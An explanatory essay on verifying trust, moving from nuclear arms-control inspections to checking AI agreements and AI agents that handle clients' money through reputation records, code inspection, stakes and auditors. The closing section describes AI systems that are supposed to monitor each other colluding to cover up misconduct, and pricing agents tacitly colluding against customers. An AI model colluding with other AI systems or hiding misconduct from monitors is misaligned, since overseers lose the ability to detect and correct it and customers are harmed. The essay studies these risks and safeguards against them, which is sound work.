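States have tried to control dangerous weapons both with and without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but includes no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest germ-weapons programme in history.

Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow relied much more on inspection. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, each side's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles, 2,692 in all. American inspectors also spent years outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory, checking what came out. Under New START, which took effect in 2011, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a missile and counted its warheads. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020. The inspections never resumed,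 and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Speed matters as well as accuracy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If that much goes missing in a form a state could use quickly, the agency aims to detect the loss within about a month, so that other states still have time to respond.

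Inspectors can also look in the wrong place. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites while Iraq worked towards a bomb in undeclared buildings. This was an undetectable deviation in the sense described earlier, because Iraq didn't have to change anything at the declared sites. In 1997 the agency introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

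### What inspectors might learn

The more an inspector can see, the more secrets the inspected side risks. In 1999, American officials said that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for spying. In 2001, the United States rejected a proposed inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because it might expose companies' secrets and its own defences against germ weapons. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this risk is a main obstacle to agreements, because access good enough to reveal cheating may also reveal how to win a war.

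Negotiators often deal with this by limiting what inspectors can see. Under New START, the host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without learning their design. The inspectors at the Soviet factory gate examined missiles as they left but did not tour the production line.

This is harder when the question is whether an object really is a warhead. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2014), by Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, proposes a method that works roughly like this:

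1. The inspector picks a warhead from a deployed missile, where a fake would be useless to its owner. This serves as the standard.
2. The host secretly loads a set of neutron detectors with a starting count. The counts are the reverse of the picture that a beam of neutrons through a real warhead would produce.
3. The inspector chooses at random which set of detectors to use on which object, so the host can't prepare a special set for a fake.
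4. The beam passes through the object and adds to the counts. If the object matches the standard, the picture and its reverse cancel out, and every detector shows about the same total.

The inspector therefore learns nothing about the design from a match. A later experiment with metal cubes showed that the idea can work, but no treaty has used it.

### Verifying an agreement on AI

An agreement to limit AI would be harder to check than a limit on missiles. Two data centres can look identical from outside while one trains a forbidden model and the other answers customers' questions. The evidence that would tell them apart, such as model weights and training methods, is what companies and governments most want to keep secret.

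*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, proposes six largely independent checks. One uses security features inside AI chips, two use monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for instance through whistleblower programmes. Anyone who wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. Baker and colleagues say that much of the technology doesn't exist yet or still needs tough testing.

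The hashing devices that Cankaya and colleagues proposed for data-centre cables are part of the same effort. They would let a state expose only a sample of its data, which can be enough to catch large violations. If 1% of the recorded data came from a forbidden training run, and an auditor could recognise it, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding some. The same checks would probably miss a violation a hundred times smaller.

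Undeclared sites remain a problem, as they were in Iraq. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes monitoring every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Sixteen such chips fit in two servers and use about 20 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect. The plan therefore depends on tracking chips from the few factories that make them and finding those already sold.

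A violation may also be impossible to undo. Inspectors can watch a state dismantle illegal missiles, but they can't prove that every copy of an illegal model is gone, because somebody can copy its weights onto a few disks.

### Losses that nobody can repair

If Bobble steals Alice's savings, she could in principle recover them through a court or an insurer, but many betrayals do harm that money can't undo. Lin stole Incognito's deposits and threatened to publish his users' records unless they paid him. He later called the threat a joke, but if he had published the records, no refund could have made them secret again. In February 2026, a judge sentenced him to 30 years in prison for running the market (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, *"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*). The sentence may deter other operators, but it doesn't help the people he cheated.

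The threat of punishment still protects Alice while Bobble is deciding what to do, but if Bobble betrays her anyway, punishing it protects only others. She therefore needs much stronger evidence when the harm is permanent. If she could still gain $25,000 but a betrayal would do harm she values at $10 million, she should trust Bobble only if she is more than 99.75% sure it is honest, instead of 80%.

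Either kind of evidence would struggle to meet that standard:

- If she starts out thinking every rate of honesty is equally likely, she needs 399 clean dealings and no betrayals, compared with three at the usual threshold. They would also have to be equally dangerous, since good conduct in small matters says little about large ones.
- If she starts out 80% sure that Bobble is honest, an inspection can make her sure enough only if it misses at most 1% of thieves. The limit of one in six is enough to deter a Bobble that cares about money, but not to identify one that wants to do harm at any price.

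Reducing what she could lose is often easier. The Alice with $1 million could hand over $100,000 at a time and get it back before sending the next part. Bobble would never gain more than 125 from a single theft, so her future business, worth 225 to it, would again be enough to keep it honest. This works only if she can discover a theft before she sends more money.

Evolution's customers could have used a similar protection. In a comment on KrebsOnSecurity's report, a reader named Nicholas Weaver said the market also offered accounts with three keys, one each for the buyer, the seller and the market. Any two could release the payment, so the operators couldn't take it alone. He thought too few people used these accounts because they were awkward and left a public trace of who had dealt with whom.

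In the xz case, slow adoption limited the damage. The backdoored versions had reached mainly test editions of Linux when Freund found them, because the editions most companies rely on adopt new software only after a delay. Koch also recommends adding independent layers of defence. If an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each of five layers, the chance of getting through all five is about 0.03%. This assumes the layers fail independently, but a single flaw in a tool as common as xz could breach several of them at once.

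## How can the two be combined, and which suits which setting?

Reputation and inspection together can deter Bobble when neither would do so alone. The following calculation does not come from a published source. It combines the earlier conditions for a record and for an inspection, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

Suppose each dealing has a 50% chance of leading to another, and inspections miss 30% of dishonest AIs.

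- **Record only:** Bobble can expect one further dealing, but it would need to expect five to stay honest.
- **Inspection only:** a dishonest AI earns 150 × 0.3 = 45 on average and an honest one earns 25, so Bobble does better by trying to steal.
- **Both:** suppose every client inspects, and any failed inspection or theft becomes public and ends Bobble's business. Honesty is now worth 25/(1 − 0.5) = 50, because Bobble keeps its future clients. An attempted theft is still worth only 45, so Bobble stays honest.

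Reputation and code inspection together deter theft if 150*e* is at most 25/(1 − δ), where *e* is the inspection's miss rate. The highest miss rate that still deters theft is one in six for a single dealing and one in three when δ is 0.5.

This works only if clients share what they find. If they keep failed inspections to themselves, Bobble can try again with the next client, and an attempted theft is worth 62.5. At least 71% of failed inspections would have to become public to prevent this. If all of them do, only a third of actual thefts need to come to light. That is useful when thefts look like malfunctions, because a failed inspection is much easier to recognise than a theft.

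A record can also reduce the number of inspections needed. Suppose inspections are perfect and δ is 0.8, slightly too low for a record to deter theft by itself. An auditor would have to inspect five AIs in six without a record, but only one in six with one. At $7,000 per inspection, this cuts the average cost per dealing from $5,833 to $1,167. For a client with ten times the usual savings, however, the auditor would have to inspect 77% of the time.

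Reputation and inspection can also be combined as evidence of whether a counterparty is honest. If Bobble's record makes Alice 60% sure that it is honest, passing an inspection with a 30% miss rate makes her 83% sure, which is enough to trust it. But this assumes that thieves with good records are no better than other thieves at fooling inspectors. The attacker in the xz case was patient enough to build a good record and fool inspectors too.

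### Linking records to inspections

The most direct way to combine the two is to keep a reputation record that counts only dealings somebody has checked. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a client who has verified a piece of work signs a statement of who did it, when and to what specification, and this becomes part of the agent's permanent record. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, also weight each entry by how informative the check was and how hard it would be to fool. Running tests counts for more than an automatic scan, and a review by an expert who tries to break the work counts for even more.

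AgentReputation keeps a separate record for each type of work. In the paper's example, a client wants someone to look for flaws in a smart contract that handles $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, but only ten security audits, all checked by automatic scanners. A newer agent has completed only 50 debugging tasks, but 30 audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would favour the agent with more experience, while AgentReputation would favour the one with more audits. That seems right, although with only 30 audits, the newer agent's true audit success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 94%.

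A reputation system also needs a rule for who may leave a rating. In one version of Ethereum's ERC-8004 specification, clients needed the agent's signed permission. The agent was supposed to sign when it accepted the task, so a client could protect her ability to complain by refusing to pay until she had the permission. The designers acknowledged that this only partly prevents spam, because a dishonest agent could still give permission to its own false identities.

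A record can also be tied to a version of the code. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that an agent's identity link its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and its past behaviour. If attestation shows which version handled each deal, Alice can check both the version's record and the company's. She needs both, because if she checked only the version's record, Bobble could retire a version after each theft and present the next one as clean. The link is only as reliable as the attestation, which is weak if the server is in Bobble's own building.

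### Who checks the inspectors?

Alice can rarely check the work of an auditor or a chip manufacturer, so inspection often depends on somebody else's reputation. This is still an improvement if the auditor has more future business to lose than Bobble does. Bobble would pay a bribe of up to $125,000 to get a dishonest AI through an inspection. If an auditor makes $1,000 profit per inspection, and accepting a bribe would certainly end its business, it has a reason to refuse only if it expects at least 125 further inspections. A firm with thousands of clients could easily meet that condition. If only one bribe in ten came to light, the auditor would need to expect 1,250 inspections.

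Bobble shouldn't choose the auditor, because auditors would then have a reason to be lenient. Chishti and colleagues suggest assigning verifiers at random, having others repeat important checks, and tracking how reliable each verifier has been.

Inspections can also reduce the stake required. If Alice inspects the AI, again with a 30% miss rate, and Bobble loses its deposit if the AI fails the inspection, the deposit can be about $29,000 instead of $125,000, even if nobody can prove a theft. But an honest Bobble would also lose its deposit if the inspector failed its AI by mistake, so it would need a way to appeal.

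*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes such a process. The agent deposits a stake before it starts, and the client can challenge the result within a set period by depositing an equal amount. If automatic rules can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. An error discovered later can still damage the agent's reputation. The matching deposit should discourage false complaints, but it could also prevent a client who has just lost her savings from challenging the result.

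### Published designs

Hu and Rong divide the ways to establish trust between agents into six kinds:

- *Claim:* the agent describes itself.
- *Brief:* the agent shows a signed credential, usually from a third party.
- *Proof:* cryptography or hardware shows what the agent did.
- *Stake:* the agent loses a deposit if it misbehaves.
- *Reputation:* others report how it has behaved.
- *Constraint:* technical limits restrict what it can do.

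One proposal combines several trust methods in four tiers based on possible harm, on the grounds that no single method is sufficient. An agent that only reads public information can rely on claims and credentials. Small, reversible payments also require signed instructions, narrow permissions and a small deposit. For high-stakes actions, the agent must provide proofs or pass independent checks, and put up a stake based on the worst possible loss. Reputation can help a client choose among agents that qualify, but it never replaces a proof. Life-critical tasks also require human oversight and limits that nobody can override.

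*Intelligent AI Delegation* gives reputation a larger role. Under its "graduated authority", agents that have earned little trust face spending limits and mandatory oversight, while those with good reputations work with minimal intervention. The paper notes that an agent could build its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. The earlier calculation supports a compromise in which a good record reduces inspections of ordinary dealings but not of unusually large ones.

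Reid and colleagues focus on who can put each safeguard in place. A company can limit how much its agent risks with strangers and require human approval for irreversible decisions. Companies that share an agreement can set cancellation periods and name arbitrators. Reputation systems and binding commitments, such as smart contracts, depend on shared infrastructure. Nobody has the authority to impose that infrastructure on the open internet, and what exists is largely immature.

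Kroehl describes a hybrid that his company, MolTrust, has run since March 2026. Each agent carries a signed permission that limits what it can do. In one example, a shopping agent can place orders but can't open a shop's administration pages. It can deal only with counterparties that score at least 60, and its permission expires after three months. Both sides sign a record of each dealing, and these records help determine the scores. Anyone can check the signatures, but one organisation still runs the registry.

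| Design | How it combines the evidence | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and Rong | Requires stronger evidence as possible harm increases | A conceptual comparison, without experiments |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | Uses records to set an agent's authority, and checks and stakes for each task | A proposal |
| Chishti and colleagues | Weights ratings by the strength of verification | A proposal with one worked example |
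| Reid and colleagues | Assigns safeguards to companies, agreements and infrastructure | A framework, with some of the safeguards already in use |
| Ethereum's ERC-8004 | Offers registries for identity, feedback and independent checks | In use, but with mostly unreliable ratings |
| Kroehl | Combines signed permissions with records of past dealings | In use, according to the company |

Payment companies may be closer to a practical combination. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an AI agent to make purchases and lets shops and banks see that an agent was involved. Hu and Rong describe a similar standard from Google, PayPal and others, the Agent Payments Protocol. A signed mandate records what the customer authorised, and disputed payments can feed into risk scores that act as a reputation. The mandate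 doesn't show that the agent made a good choice. The protocol relies at first on a list of approved participants, so it avoids much of the problem of dealing with strangers.

*Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) describes most other work on blockchain-based trust for agents as local protocols, proposals or prototypes of a single component. Nobody seems to have tested whether a combined system prevents more thefts than a reputation record or code inspections alone.

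### Choosing for a particular setting

If Alice can't use both reputation and code inspection, her choice depends mainly on how large the deal is, how easily Bobble can change its name, and how readable its program is.

| Setting | Better suited | Why | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent small dealings | Reputation | An inspection would cost more than a client could gain | Many clients can share one inspection, or thefts rarely come to light |
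| Open networks with free identities | Inspection | A cheat can drop a bad record or invent a good one | Somebody issues identities that are hard to replace |
| Rare large dealings | Inspection | One theft can be worth more than all future business | The parties can split the dealing into small parts, or Bobble can prepare a disguise that inspectors miss |
| Short readable programs | Inspection | Alice can find out what the program will do before she risks anything | The program takes orders from outside, or Bobble can't prove that it is running |
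| Opaque AI models | Reputation, with limits on what the AI can do | Nobody can reliably predict a model's behaviour from its weights | A short program can govern the dealing, or Bobble keeps changing the model |
| Confidential procedures | Reputation | Clients can judge the results without seeing the method | Bobble can prove the property that matters, or show the procedure to a trusted auditor |

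Sharing an inspection can make it practical even for small dealings. If a client has only $100 to invest, and the payoffs shrink in proportion, an inspection is worth less than $20 to her, so more than 350 such clients would have to share one that costs $7,000. They would also need to know that they were all dealing with the same version of the AI, which attestation can confirm.

Several settings can also apply at once. For example, a model with unreadable weights might handle a rare, large deal on an open network, where its record is easy to fake. If Alice can't limit what the AI does with her money, she may do best to walk away.

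### Who can afford to be trusted?

Verification favours people who can pay for it. With the payoffs in Alice's game, a $7,000 inspection is worthwhile only for someone with more than $35,000 in savings. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that safety could become a "luxury good", leaving poorer users with unverified agents. Competition could make this worse, because agents that skip expensive checks can charge less. The paper therefore calls for a minimum level of reliability for everyone and mandatory checks for some tasks, such as financial transactions and handling health data.

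Mandatory checks could hurt the people they are supposed to protect if each client had to pay for her own, because a $7,000 check on every account would exclude small savers. The rule would work much better if Bobble had to pay for one public inspection of each version of its AI and spread the cost over all its clients.

Richer parties could also buy AI assistants with better judgement. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users. Such assistants may also be better at inspecting programs, or at disguising them.

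Stakes create a similar problem for sellers. Hu and Rong note that high stakes favour wealthy participants and could concentrate the market. They recommend small deposits for low-impact tasks and larger ones as an agent gains more power to do harm. This lets a poor newcomer start work, but not on large accounts.

Reputation favours established firms. Hu and Rong note that it can amplify existing inequalities, presumably because firms with good records attract more clients and then build even better records. A marketplace can't remove this advantage completely without weakening established firms' reason to stay honest.

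A marketplace can give newcomers other ways to prove themselves. Chishti and colleagues suggest demonstration tasks, sandboxed work or a higher stake, but say the right balance still needs testing. Accepting either a long record or a successful inspection would also be fairer to newcomers than relying only on ratings, as long as they can afford the inspection.

### When cooperation is collusion

So far, cooperation between Alice and Bobble has benefited both of them and harmed nobody else. But cooperation could harm others in the case that worries Duclaux and colleagues, where AI systems are supposed to check each other. If each system could gain by reporting the other's misconduct, but both would prefer that neither did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means covering up each other's misconduct. Letting such systems read each other's code could therefore make them worse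 at checking each other.

The researchers reply that designers can control what the systems learn about each other. Alice's safety doesn't require mutual transparency, because Bobble's AI doesn't need to inspect hers. Similarly, an AI that checks another's work needs to see the work, but not the code that determines how the other AI would respond to a report.

Hiding the code may not be enough. Duclaux and colleagues point out that agents may know they come from the same model family, which could already tell them a lot about each other. Using models from different developers would reduce this problem. Transparency generally increased cooperation between the simple programs in the researchers' simulations, but it is uncertain whether it would do the same for real AI systems.

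Companies' agents can also collude against customers without reading each other's code. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which found that profit margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate, but each could learn that rivals would match a price cut, so cutting prices would not raise its profits.

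Reid and colleagues recommend that marketplaces monitor prices across all sellers and automatically suspend agents that appear to be colluding. Companies have to accept this as a condition of joining, because they profit from the collusion and have little reason to stop it. Public records can make the problem worse, since they help sellers notice and punish anyone who cuts prices. A marketplace could reduce this risk by keeping detailed sales histories private and publishing only what customers need to choose a seller.
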